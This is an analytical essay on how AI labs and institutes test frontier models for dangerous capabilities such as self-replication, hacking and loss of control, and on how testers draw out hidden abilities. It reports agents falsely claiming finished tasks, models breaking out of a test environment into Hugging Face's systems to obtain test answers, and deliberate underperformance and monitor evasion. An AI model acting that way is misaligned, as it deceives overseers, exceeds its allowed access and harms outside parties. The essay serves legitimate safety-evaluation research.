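The team divided each ability further, into tasks that an agent could attempt and a program could score. This produced 20 evaluations with 65 tasks in total (a diagram in the announcement gives 86). In one, the agent has to open a cloud computing account, with simulated email and text-message checks. In another, it has to get through a mock version of a bank's identity check. In one of the replication tasks, the agent has to set up a copy of itself on a network of machines, and the copy is then tested on whether it can do the same. The agents worked in an isolated environment, with imitations of outside companies' services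 where possible.

AISI tested seven frontier models, and none could do everything on the list. The best model scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 evaluations, and on 9 when AISI counted only the hardest versions. These scores are *pass@10*, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts. If attempts are independent, an agent that succeeds on only 6.7% of them still has a pass@10 of 50%. The measure suits a threat in which an agent can keep trying unnoticed, but it overstates what the agent could do if one failure would expose it.

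The models were good at using cloud companies' websites and handling cryptocurrency. All of them failed the identity check, and they struggled to set up copies of themselves that would keep running and to get past realistic protection around model weights. They sometimes failed for reasons other than a lack of ability. They claimed to have finished tasks without doing anything, skipped steps that seemed ethically dubious, or noticed that the environment was simulated and refused to continue.

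The steep rise in AISI's replication scores between 2023 and 2025 was measured on only 11 of the 20 evaluations. Two models had reached success rates of over 60% by summer 2025, but these are success rates on part of the benchmark, so they cannot be compared directly with the pass@10 results.

### Does failing one part mean failing the whole?

The AI Security Institute (AISI) claims only that a model that can't do all the RepliBench tasks probably can't replicate, provided AISI has broken the problem down correctly.

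The reasoning from a failed part to a failed whole is sound when every part is necessary. Let $p_i$ be the chance that an agent completes step $i$. Then

$$P(\text{all steps}) \le \min_i p_i,$$

whether or not the steps are independent. An agent that almost never manages one required step will almost never complete the sequence, however good it is at the others. But if several routes lead to the same end, and $r_j$ is the chance of succeeding by route $j$ when the agent tries it, an agent that picks its best route succeeds with probability

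$$P(\text{success}) = \max_j r_j.$$

Testers learn nothing about the other routes from a score of zero on one. Barnett and Thiergart make this objection to proxy tasks in general, arguing that failure at the proxy is weak evidence of safety if there is a path the evaluators did not anticipate.

For example, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026), which Anthropic published in October 2026, reports tests of models that anyone can download. Such a model doesn't need to get its weights out of a developer's systems. If it spreads by taking over other people's poorly secured devices, it doesn't need a bank account or a cloud account either. It could fail RepliBench's identity check every time and still replicate. AISI's breakdown remains reasonable for a closed frontier model that would have to rent servers, but a low score is much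 less reassuring for a downloadable model.

Zhou and Freeman also tested the steps together on a simulated network of eight machines, which Nolan (2026) describes in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*. An agent had to find the other machines, copy itself to each and get a working model running there. GLM-5.2, a large downloadable model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight in four of five trials. Smaller models managed many of the individual steps but could not complete the whole sequence. This is to be expected, since an agent that completes each of five independent steps 80% of the time completes all five only 33% of the time.

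The software executive Gregory Kurtzer objected that Anthropic's own test program had launched the agents, that the researchers had told them to spread, and that the target machines required no password. "The experiment was engineered to succeed," he wrote, adding that it still failed to demonstrate the headline claim. Palisade Research, an AI safety group, drew a similar reply when it also reported that models can copy themselves to other machines unaided. According to Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, the security expert Jamieson O'Reilly compared many such test environments to "soft jelly". These are fair objections to treating the results as a forecast of what would happen on the real internet. But they do not show that a model has to pass every part of RepliBench, because that assumption is false if there is a second plausible route.

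### Thresholds that nobody can test

A score affects what a company does only if the company has said which score matters. Developers do this in safety frameworks, where they name levels of capability and promise precautions for each. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches "High" in any of these areas needs safeguards before release. A model that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development, and OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet the Critical standard.

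OpenAI lists autonomous replication separately as a research topic because it does not consider the threat model mature enough. The framework therefore has no High or Critical level for replication, so even a perfect score on RepliBench would not by itself cross a threshold.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a newer document meant to satisfy Californian and European law, does include loss of control, with three tiers that OpenAI calls exploratory except where they concern self-improvement. It also covers smaller harms, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, while the older framework is about thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

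| Threshold | What the model must do, in brief | What testers would have to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Self-improvement, High | Help as much as a strong mid-career research engineer assigned to every OpenAI researcher, compared with 2024 | How to measure the help such an engineer would have given |
| Self-improvement, Critical | Be a superhuman research scientist, or produce a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | What makes a scientist superhuman, and how large a generation is |
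| Cybersecurity, Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems, or carry out a novel attack on well-defended targets from a general goal alone | How many systems are "many", and whether the model must show every level |
| Loss of control, Tier 3 | Outdo the best experts on most complex projects, with such stealth that monitoring cannot reliably detect or rule out evasion | What evidence would reveal evasion that monitoring misses |

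A threshold can be tested only if people can agree beforehand on what result would show that a model had crossed it. The wording for Tier 3 makes this especially hard. The tier is supposed to separate well-behaved models from models that are too stealthy for the monitors, but the monitors can report nothing in either case. Testers could get further by instructing a model to evade a particular monitor and counting how often it succeeds, but someone would still have to choose the monitor, the task and the success rate that counts as crossing the threshold.

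More precise wording can have a drawback too. "A fifth of the time" is the most measurable phrase in the table, but OpenAI could confirm it only after several months of very rapid progress, when a warning would be late. OpenAI calls it a lagging indicator and pairs it with a leading one, the superhuman scientist, which could give earlier warning but is much harder to define.

OpenAI sets some scores in advance. Its automated evaluations have "indicative thresholds", levels of performance that suggest a model may have reached High or Critical. An internal group judges these results together with other evidence, and the company's leadership makes the final decision. Some judgement is sensible, since a test may be faulty. But the framework describes High and Critical only in words and does not publish the indicative scores. A forum post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, notes that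 it does not discuss the details of the evaluations either.

The wording became a practical problem in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has ...*, Nolan (2026) asked whether the models had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. Tyler Johnson, who runs the watchdog group the Midas Project, thought that on a plain reading they had. But he conceded that the phrase "all severity levels" left room for dispute, because the threshold might require more serious flaws than those the models had used. OpenAI did not answer the question directly.

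In an earlier dispute, in February 2026, critics accused OpenAI of leaving out safeguards against misalignment that its framework required once GPT-5.3-Codex had reached High in cybersecurity. OpenAI replied that those safeguards applied only when a model was also capable of long-range autonomy, which GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated. The framework describes long-range autonomy in general terms but treats it as a research topic and sets no threshold for it, so neither side could point to a test result that would have settled the dispute.

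OpenAI partly got around the problem in August. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached Critical. Without waiting for proof, it tightened security and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet the new requirements. This is a better way to assign the burden of proof, because a vague threshold now counts against the developer instead of for it. But someone still has to decide how much evidence is enough to rule a capability out, and OpenAI made that decision about its own model.

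### How much warning precursors give

Testing for precursors is useful only if they appear early enough. If a company tests its models every three months and needs another four to build safeguards, a precursor has to show up at least seven months before the dangerous ability does. Barnett and Thiergart argue that nobody has a reliable way to predict this gap. A precursor and the dangerous ability might both result from some other improvement and arrive together, or a model might gain several precursors in a single jump. A model might also acquire the dangerous ability without ever showing the precursor that testers were watching for.

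Progress so far has been fairly steady. The replication scores took more than two years to reach 60%, which was ample time to notice the rise. METR relied on similarly steady progress in its November 2025 report. It estimated that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, then extended the past trend on pessimistic assumptions, including that OpenAI might have been using an equally capable model internally before the release. In the worst case, the time horizon would reach 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR thought most reasonable versions of the calculation would stay under 20 hours, and that even 20 hours was too short for either rapid automation of research or rogue replication.

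METR's projection covered OpenAI's models and assumed no sudden breakthrough. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, a model from another company, already had a time horizon of about 12 hours. This shows METR was right to plan for growth much faster than average, though it does not contradict the projection.

OpenAI's experience with cybersecurity is less encouraging. In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became its first model at the High level. By 7 August, the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, so it had about six months' warning after the first High model. In 2025 OpenAI had written that it expected to update its framework before any model reached Critical, but in August it was still applying the 2025 wording.

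The lower threshold did come first, as intended, but OpenAI also hadn't finished the precautions that this warning was meant to prompt. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the Hugging Face incident and the finding about Astra together led it to pause reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 18 August.

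### Threats missing from the list

Even well-built tasks cover only threats that someone has thought of. Barnett and Thiergart consider this a smaller problem for deliberate misuse, because evaluators can ask experts how human attackers would proceed. But an AI system acting on its own might find a route that no expert has considered. METR acknowledges this limit in its own work, and says that AI systems could contribute to a takeover without either research automation or rogue replication.

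The Hugging Face incident shows how easily threat models can miss a kind of attack. The models attacked an outside company to get the answers to a cybersecurity test they were taking, not to copy themselves, speed up research or sabotage OpenAI. None of METR's three threat models describes a system that cheats this way, though tests of hacking ability could have shown that such a break-in was possible.

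Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to make developers publish the assumptions behind their evaluations and justify them to outside experts. They say development should stop if the justification is inadequate. Applied strictly, this rule would stop almost any developer whose case for safety rests on evaluations, since nobody can prove that a list of possible threats is complete. Disclosing the assumptions is easier, and it is useful even when the justification is incomplete, because readers can see where the argument could fail.

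METR has since adopted a version of that disclosure. For GPT-5 it gave OpenAI an "assurance checklist", and the *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025) says the answers increased METR's confidence that the measured capabilities were not misleading. The report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max lists five assumptions and OpenAI's statements supporting them. OpenAI stated, for example, that it had not directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning, and that it had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically. METR had not verified these statements, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the report before publication.

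METR also announced in its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) that it would assess the risk from each company as a whole instead of concentrating on one model at a time. It still publishes evaluations of single models, including one of Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. But METR now proposes to ask how much AI is accelerating a company's own research, whether the agents working there could get away with serious harm, and what the company's internal incidents show about its models' alignment. The question about agents covers much of the sabotage that METR had set aside as too hard to define. Studying real incidents may also uncover threats nobody had listed, but only if the company records the incidents and lets outsiders examine them.

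## Drawing out the most a model can do

A company can choose its tasks and threshold well and still get a misleading score, because the result also depends on how much help the testers give the model. An agent may fail because it refused to start, because its software cut off half the instructions, or because it reached its computing limit just before finishing. Elicitation removes such obstacles, so a low score is more likely to mean a weak model.

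Testers usually start with a version of the model that doesn't refuse. They then improve its prompts, give it tools, a better scaffold and more compute, and let it try each task several times. If they have enough access, they also train it further on tasks like those in the test.

### Removing refusals

Developers train the models they release to refuse dangerous requests, and a refusal scores zero however much the model knows. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tested gpt-oss, which the company was preparing to release for anyone to download. The version meant for release scored zero on one set of long written questions about biological threats because it refused to answer. The team then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and the model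 kept its general abilities. With further training in biology, it scored above human experts on the same questions.

Refusals explained only part of the jump, because the extra training also added some skill. Most of the team's other biology tests used harmless questions, which the released model did not refuse to answer. Refusals matter more when a test openly resembles the harm, such as when testers ask an agent to copy itself to another machine or get past a monitor.

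OpenAI promises in its Preparedness Framework to test a version of a model that almost never refuses requests, which may require making a separate model. Outside testers usually depend on the developer for such a version. Without one, they need workarounds, such as rewriting an agent's refusals by hand, as METR's team did in 2023.

### Prompts, tools and scaffolds

Better prompts are the easiest improvement to make. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* suggests prompts that encourage a model to think strategically or to break a task into parts. A prompt can also supply simple facts the model lacks, such as today's date or how its tools work.

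The effect of prompts alone is hard to measure because they usually change together with the rest of the scaffold. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed results for 18 models on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a Princeton project that runs models with more than one scaffold, but their data were too coarse to separate the effect of prompts from that of tools or memory. AISI cites research estimating that elicitation techniques combined help about as much as using five to twenty times as much computing power in training.

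Typical tools are a command line, a Python interpreter and a web browser. Scaffolds differ in how they let the model use these, what they keep in its memory, and whether they make it check its work before going on.

Changing the scaffold can greatly affect a model's score. The leaderboard includes CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce the results of scientific papers from the original code and data. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, a December 2025 post by the leaderboard's team, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% with the team's standard scaffold and 78% with Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent. The higher-scoring run also cost less. The leaderboard's page for *Claude Code* lists a cost of $87, while its page for *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* lists $169 with the standard scaffold.

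The older Opus 4.1 did worse with Claude Code, scoring 42% instead of 51%. The team thought the models might differ because Anthropic had tuned its newer ones to work with Claude Code, or because the standard scaffold's detailed instructions, which had helped weaker models, got in the way of a stronger one. The team also found grading errors. It accepted Opus 4.5's answers on eight tasks after checking them by hand and dropped a ninth task that had become impossible, which brought Opus 4.5's score to 95%.

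METR looked for a similar gain and did not find one. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compares Claude Code with ReAct, a simple loop of acting and reading the result, both running Opus 4.5. It also compares Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with METR's Triframe, both running GPT-5. In Triframe, copies of the model give advice, propose several possible actions and rate them before the agent acts. METR repeatedly resampled its results to see how often each product did better. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%.

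One reason may be that companies build these products for people who check in on the work. For example, GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering more help, although there was no user to reply. METR's scaffolds also probably suited these two models already, whereas the standard CORE-Bench scaffold suited Opus 4.5 badly. If so, a tester who starts with a poor scaffold has much more to gain from changing it.

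AISI's older results also suggest that the benefit of scaffolding varies over time. In late 2024, the best scaffolds had an average success rate on SWE-bench almost 40% higher than that of the best model in a minimal scaffold. The gap later narrowed, but AISI could not tell whether scaffolds had become less important or the benchmark too easy.

To find a model's maximum capability, Gundlach and colleagues recommend trying several scaffolds and taking the best result. That seems right for a safety test, but they add that a scaffold designed for one benchmark may not work well elsewhere. Comparing only success rates can also hide differences in efficiency. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* found that changing the scaffold altered a model's success rate by at most 8 percentage points but altered the amount of text it processed per solved task by a factor of up to 40. A wasteful scaffold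 would therefore lower the success rate much more if the amount of text the model could process were tightly limited.

### Raising the computing budget

Testers usually measure that budget in tokens, the short pieces of text a model reads and writes. An agent uses them up as it reasons, runs commands and rereads its earlier work. When it reaches the limit, testers count the task as a failure.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* shows how much a limit on tokens can matter. At an 80% success rate, AISI estimated that the best models' time horizon on hacking tasks was roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million. The larger budget also made the past year's progress look about 60% faster. Newer models made better use of the extra tokens, so a budget that was once generous limited them more than it limited older models.

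AISI estimates that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for one that takes an hour, and billions for one that takes a week. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, which are often the ones that matter most for loss of control.

Testers don't have to run every budget separately. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave agents very large budgets and recorded when each run first reached a correct answer. For tasks that are either solved or not, let $\kappa_i$ be the number of tokens that run $i$ had used by then, with $\kappa_i = \infty$ if it never succeeded. The score at a budget of $t$ tokens is

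$$S(t) = \frac{\text{number of runs with } \kappa_i \le t}{\text{number of runs}}.$$

Evaluators can use runs at a large token budget to plot a curve estimating what the score would have been at each smaller budget. The estimate is imperfect because an agent that knows it has few tokens left may change its approach or submit in a hurry. If the curve is still rising at the largest budget, the model could probably score higher with more tokens. McFadyen and colleagues, most of them at AISI, treat a curve as having levelled off when its slope at the largest budget is below one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens.

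Their results for six models show that the gain depends heavily on the benchmark and on how much its users already spend:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Expert mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| TerminalBench | Work on a command line | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
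| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench | Medical questions | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The FrontierMath figure rests on only 12 problems and varied widely. Tokens still matter on the two software benchmarks, where the gains were small but the usual budgets are already large. AISI reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on those two by about 25%. On HealthBench, all six models levelled off within the small usual budget. AISI thinks extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code.

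An agent that runs out of tokens would not necessarily have succeeded with more. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a model that reached its token limit in about 81% of its failed attempts on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, but substantially increasing the limit made almost no difference. On the same benchmark, *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that letting Claude Opus 4.8 spend more than $0.80 per task raised its success rate by 18.8 percentage points. GPT-5.5 gained only 2.6 points, because most of the tasks it could solve cost less than $0.80. METR raised the budget of Opus 4.5 in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million tokens, and the model's time horizon barely changed.

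Testers cannot tell in advance which of these cases they have. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, another AISI study, tested models released up to February 2026 and found gains of up to 59% from raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens, with no sign of levelling off. McFadyen and colleagues later found that two models did level off on one of the same simulated networks. Mythos Preview did so at a high score, and the older Sonnet 4.5 did so apparently because it could get no further.

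### Giving the model several attempts

Repeated attempts can turn an unreliable ability into a dependable one. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of completing a task, and each attempt is independent. The chance that all 20 attempts fail is $0.9^{20}$, or about 12%, so the chance of at least one success is

$$1 - (1-0.1)^{20} \approx 0.88.$$

The 88% chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is useful only if someone or something can recognise the successful attempt. An agent trying to open a cloud computing account gets confirmation when an attempt works, and can stop there. But an agent that writes 20 plans for deceiving a particular official, and can't test them, has to choose one. If it chooses at random, its chance of success is still 10%.

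An imperfect check falls somewhere between these extremes. Suppose the agent always recognises a correct answer but also accepts 10% of its wrong ones, and submits the first answer it accepts. On each attempt it has a 10% chance of accepting a correct answer and a 9% chance of accepting a wrong one. Its chance of submitting a correct answer within 20 attempts is then

$$\frac{0.10}{0.10+0.09}\left(1-0.81^{20}\right) \approx 0.52.$$

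A fairly accurate check cut the success rate from 88% to 52%. Most attempts fail, so even a check that rarely accepts a wrong answer will accept nearly as many wrong answers as right ones.

McFadyen and colleagues measured how much feedback helps models that try a question again. On Humanity's Last Exam, models told after each answer whether it was correct gained 25.2 percentage points from trying again, while those told only that their answer "has been saved" gained 9.3. Even the smaller figure overstates the improvement, because the team counted a run as successful if any of its answers was correct. When it counted only the first or last answer, scores without feedback fell on most benchmarks. Wallace and colleagues instead had several copies of the model answer each question and took the most common answer, but this did not improve scores on the two biology tests they tried.

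The calculation can also mislead if 10% is an average over several tasks. An agent that always completes a tenth of the tasks and never completes the rest also averages 10%, but giving it 20 attempts at each task won't raise that average. Testers therefore need the success rate for each task to estimate how much repeated attempts help.

Repeated attempts also cost money. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes a measure proposed by the security company Irregular, which divides the total cost of all attempts by the number of successes. At $10 an attempt and a 10% success rate, each success costs about $100, which a determined attacker may consider cheap.

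### Training the model for the test

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further. It can bring out an ability that prompts and tools don't, but it can also teach the model something new. Whether fine-tuning is a fair test depends on whether the people or systems in the threat model could also fine-tune the model that way.

Anyone who downloads a model can fine-tune it, so Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss themselves before its release. They imagined an adversary who had technical expertise and millions of dollars for computing but could not build such a model from scratch. They used OpenAI's own training methods, let the model practise with a web browser, and gave it biology questions collected with the help of experts. They also had another model, o3, insert errors into published laboratory instructions so that gpt-oss could learn to find them.

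The training substantially improved the model's scores on many biology tests. But the model fell short of human experts at correcting laboratory instructions, even though it had practised this. It also did worse than o3 on all but one of OpenAI's biology tests. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that an internal safety group reviewed the work and concluded that the model had not reached the High threshold in biology or cybersecurity.

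This is much stronger evidence than a test of the released model, but it has gaps. The team did not fine-tune the model for AI self-improvement, which is more closely related to loss of control, because it considered the model far from the High threshold in that area and doubted that more training would help much. It also did not fine-tune the other downloadable models it used for comparison, so the comparison underestimates how dangerous those models could become, as Wallace and colleagues acknowledge.

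### Practising on one set of tasks and testing on another

With so many possible improvements, testers need a rule for deciding which ones to make and when to stop. METR proposed such a procedure in 2024. It separates the tasks into a development set, which testers use to improve the agent, and a test set, which produces the final score:

1. Train the model to follow instructions and use tools, and give it the best available scaffold.
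2. Run it on the development set and read the records of its failures.
3. Sort the failures by cause, fix what can be fixed, and run the tasks again.
4. Stop when every major cause has been dealt with, or when the five most important have been and new ones keep appearing.
5. Run the test set, correct only the kinds of failure that the rules allow, and report the result.

METR calls a failure *spurious* if it has little to do with ability and the same simple fix would work on almost any task. Examples are a bug that cuts off the instructions, an ethical refusal, or an agent that submits its answer without checking it when it has plenty of tokens left. A *real* failure has no obvious fix, such as when a model misunderstands a difficult technical idea. A failure is a *tradeoff* if fixing it on one task could cause problems on another. For example, an agent may check every step so carefully that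 it runs out of tokens, but telling it to hurry could cause mistakes on other tasks.

Testers should try to fix real failures on the development set but must not fix those that appear on the test set. Otherwise the final score would partly measure how well the testers had learned the test. For example, they might notice that an agent had missed a faulty setting on a test task and add a line to its prompt about checking that setting. The agent would then pass the task, but it would have no such hint on an unfamiliar problem.

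Picking the best of many prompts by their scores on the test set also inflates the result, even if nobody gives away an answer. Suppose 20 prompts are equally good, with a true success rate of 30%, and testers try each on the same 50 tasks. If the results vary independently, the best prompt will score about 42% on average through luck alone. That prompt would average about 30% on a fresh set of tasks.

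METR makes an exception for spurious failures, which testers should correct even on the test set. They can fix the problem and rerun the task, continue from the point of failure, or count the run as a success. This could overstate the agent's capabilities, but in a safety test that is usually better than understating them. METR also warns testers not to use their discretion to lower the total score. If the score drops significantly after they exclude or repeat runs, METR treats the drop as a sign of manipulation.

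The procedure includes some checks on the testers' work. If an agent does much better on the development set than on the test set, the testers may have tailored it too closely to the development tasks, which could have made it worse at others. If it fails many easy tasks, the elicitation may be poor. An outside reviewer should be able to see from the record of each failed run why the testers left it as a failure. The testers should also declare that they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically, and ideally another team would later try to find one.

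METR had not yet carried out a full evaluation this way when it published the guidelines, which it called "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses". Sorting failures into real and spurious is probably the hardest part to apply consistently, since two testers may disagree about whether a failure has an easy fix. The sorting also goes out of date, because better training or tools can turn a real failure into a spurious one.

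AISI's protocol puts more emphasis on experimental design. Its teams set a baseline, run a pilot study, keep test material out of the development work, and report techniques that failed as well as those that worked. They also vary the elicitation to represent attackers with different skills, knowledge and computing budgets. A technique that needs a team of specialists should count towards an estimate of what a government could do with a model, but perhaps not what a lone amateur could do.

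To compare models over time, AISI has kept a limit of 2.5 million tokens and a simple scaffold, although it acknowledges that this understates what models can do. Without the limit, the best models succeeded so often that AISI could no longer calculate a time horizon from its tasks. Results under this limit are useful for comparing models, but decisions about whether a model is dangerous should rest on results from larger token budgets.

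### Finding an ability that researchers have hidden

Testers can check their elicitation methods on a model whose true ability they know. METR suggests using a *password-locked* model, which researchers have trained to perform badly unless the prompt contains a password. Good methods should recover the ability without the password.

*The Elicitation Game* (2025) used such models to compare prompting, activation steering and fine-tuning. Activation steering changes a model's internal activity while it runs, to push it towards certain behaviour. The paper also introduced a new way to hide abilities, based on circuit-breaking, which trains a model so that its internal activity is disrupted when it would otherwise produce a particular kind of output. Models trained this way resisted elicitation better than ordinary password-locked ones.

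On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the hidden abilities of both kinds of model, but steering did not. On a programming task, only fine-tuning recovered the abilities the researchers had hidden with the new method. Combining techniques also seemed to help. The researchers recommend fine-tuning whenever testers have the access it requires.

Because the two kinds of task differ, an easy check can mislead. A team that tried its prompts only on multiple-choice questions might conclude that prompting was enough and miss a hidden ability to write code. That mistake would matter in a test of autonomous replication, where most of the skills are closer to programming than to answering multiple-choice questions.

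Success on these models is still limited evidence about others. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* points out that researchers deliberately made these models underperform, so a model that came to underperform in some other way might respond differently. These experiments also test only whether a method can recover an ability that researchers have already seen, not how much more a model could do if someone found a new way to bring it out.

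### How much can elicitation rule out?

In its framework, OpenAI calls any single attempt at elicitation "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what a model may do in real use. Better scaffolds and techniques keep appearing, so OpenAI says it will watch for them and repeat its tests when necessary. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* agrees that evaluations give a lower bound, but objects that "the whole point is to upper-bound capabilities".

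OpenAI is right about what a score shows, but a company needs to know more than that, as the critic argues. A company that treats a model as safe because it solves only 20% of the tasks is assuming that the model can't do much better. To justify that assumption, the company needs an argument that nobody in its threat model will get much better performance from the model than the testers did.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, says such an argument needs testers who are at least as capable as the human attackers they stand in for. In its example, 100 full-time contractors would probably be more numerous and more skilled than the lone terrorists they represented. They would not match the numbers and skill of everyone who might experiment with a downloadable model over the following years. A company that keeps its model secure can also retest it as techniques improve and restrict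 it if the results get worse, whereas a company cannot take back a model that people have downloaded.

Showing that a test has drawn out the most a model can do is harder when the concern is the model itself, as it is for most loss-of-control threats. Testers then have to rule out every reason why the model might do better in use than in the test, including deliberate underperformance. Prompting a model that doesn't refuse may be enough if its training has already removed those reasons. But a model might underperform on only a few important tasks, and general training would do little to change that. Testers would then need to train it on similar tasks and show that this training worked.

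Even then, training may not bring out everything a model can do. Fine-tuning on human demonstrations teaches a model to work as people do, which may not be its best approach. Redwood notes that on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, agents checked their score about eight times as often as human experts did. Reinforcement learning lets a model find its own methods, but it can reinforce only what the model tries, so testers will not see a successful strategy that never comes up during training.

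Redwood does not think companies need to settle all these questions now. It accepts simpler methods if companies explain their assumptions and have good reasons for them. That is a reasonable standard, but it means a published score needs to come with an explanation of how the testers obtained it.

Other critics think companies are not using the methods they already have. In *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, a former OpenAI employee argues that developers underestimate risk by not testing versions trained for particular dangerous tasks. The author found that only OpenAI had committed to testing such versions, and that public reports gave limited evidence that OpenAI was doing so. A commenter whose team had worked on early tests of dangerous capabilities recalled thinking in 2022 that the tests would be "worse than useless" unless they eventually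 included fine-tuning.

The criticism of low scores is sound, but "worse than useless" goes too far, since a high score is informative however little effort it took to get. The gpt-oss tests show that a developer can do this kind of fine-tuning, at least for two areas of risk.

OpenAI says the amount of elicitation should match the access an attacker would have. Under its framework, fine-tuning is appropriate when the company will release a model's weights. Someone using a closed model through the chat product cannot retrain it, so a score after fine-tuning could exaggerate what that person could do. This argument is good where ordinary users are the threat, but weaker if thieves might steal the weights or employees might modify the model, both of which METR lists as reasons to test enhanced versions. It also barely applies to a model acting on its own, because fine-tuning is then a way to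 find abilities the model has but did not show.

Cost is a more practical objection. AISI's hacking tests with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 a run on average and never more than $60. At that average, 100 tasks with ten attempts each would cost $10,000, and trying a second scaffold would double the cost. A frontier developer can easily afford this, but a small outside group may not be able to. Fine-tuning also takes specialist data, skilled staff and access to the model's weights.

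Larger token budgets also bring diminishing returns. In AISI's tests, each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. If going from 10 million to 20 million tokens adds three points, adding three more requires a budget of 40 million. AISI is therefore trying to find the smallest budget that gives a useful answer, and to predict results at large budgets from runs with smaller ones.

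A developer that can't do more elicitation can leave a wider safety margin instead. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens but might reach 30% with 50 million. A company that would restrict a model at a 30% success rate, but tests with only 2 million tokens, should be prepared to restrict it at 5%.

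## Running the tasks and computing a result

Once testers have chosen a model, a scaffold and a token budget, they run the agent and turn its passes and failures into a result. METR's time horizon is a useful example of this stage because METR publishes its method and much of its data, and because the measurement has been influential. The statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) write in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that METR's chart of it helped build support for slowing AI development.

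### Timing people on the tasks

METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person, so it needs human completion times before it can score a model. *Time Horizon 1.1* describes the suite METR introduced in January 2026, which has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The easiest, such as answering a factual question about a programming language, take a few seconds. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) describes one of the hardest, repairing the control program of a four-wheeled robot whose wheels slip, which takes a programmer about 30 hours.

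Every task is self-contained, and a program can score it. Each task must also be a single piece of work. A thousand one-hour maths problems would count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could divide them up and finish in an hour.

To time the tasks, METR hires professionals who average about five years' experience and asks them to work as fast as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agent. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the official length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is $\sqrt{1 \times 4} = 2$ hours, while the ordinary average would be 2.5. One very slow attempt therefore affects the result less.

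Nguyen and Fithian report that METR relies on an expert's estimate for the 29% of tasks where it has no usable timings. Most of the long tasks are in this group. METR lists 31 tasks at eight hours or more, and it had timed people on only five of them.

Even the measured times are rough. An analysis by METR suggests that 80% of individual attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates fall within a factor of four. A task that an expert estimates at eight hours might take two hours or 32.

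METR's times are probably too long because the people it tests have never seen the code before. Like new employees, they take longer than someone who knows the project. METR also leaves out failed attempts, which biases the times downward. It does this because people often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task. But if three people give up after six hours and a fourth finishes in three, METR records the task as taking three hours. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, an outside reanalysis by ErnestScribbler (2026), found that accounting for failed attempts raised models' horizons by 28–47%.

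### Running the agent

After tuning the agent on a small development set, METR starts six independent runs of each task in a larger test set, or about a thousand runs by its count. Another METR post gives eight as the typical number of attempts per task. The agent works until it finishes or reaches its limit on tokens or time, and each run counts as a success or a failure.

METR needs a pass mark for tasks scored on a sliding scale. RE-Bench has five research tasks, all rated at eight hours. The pass mark is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours, according to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the method.

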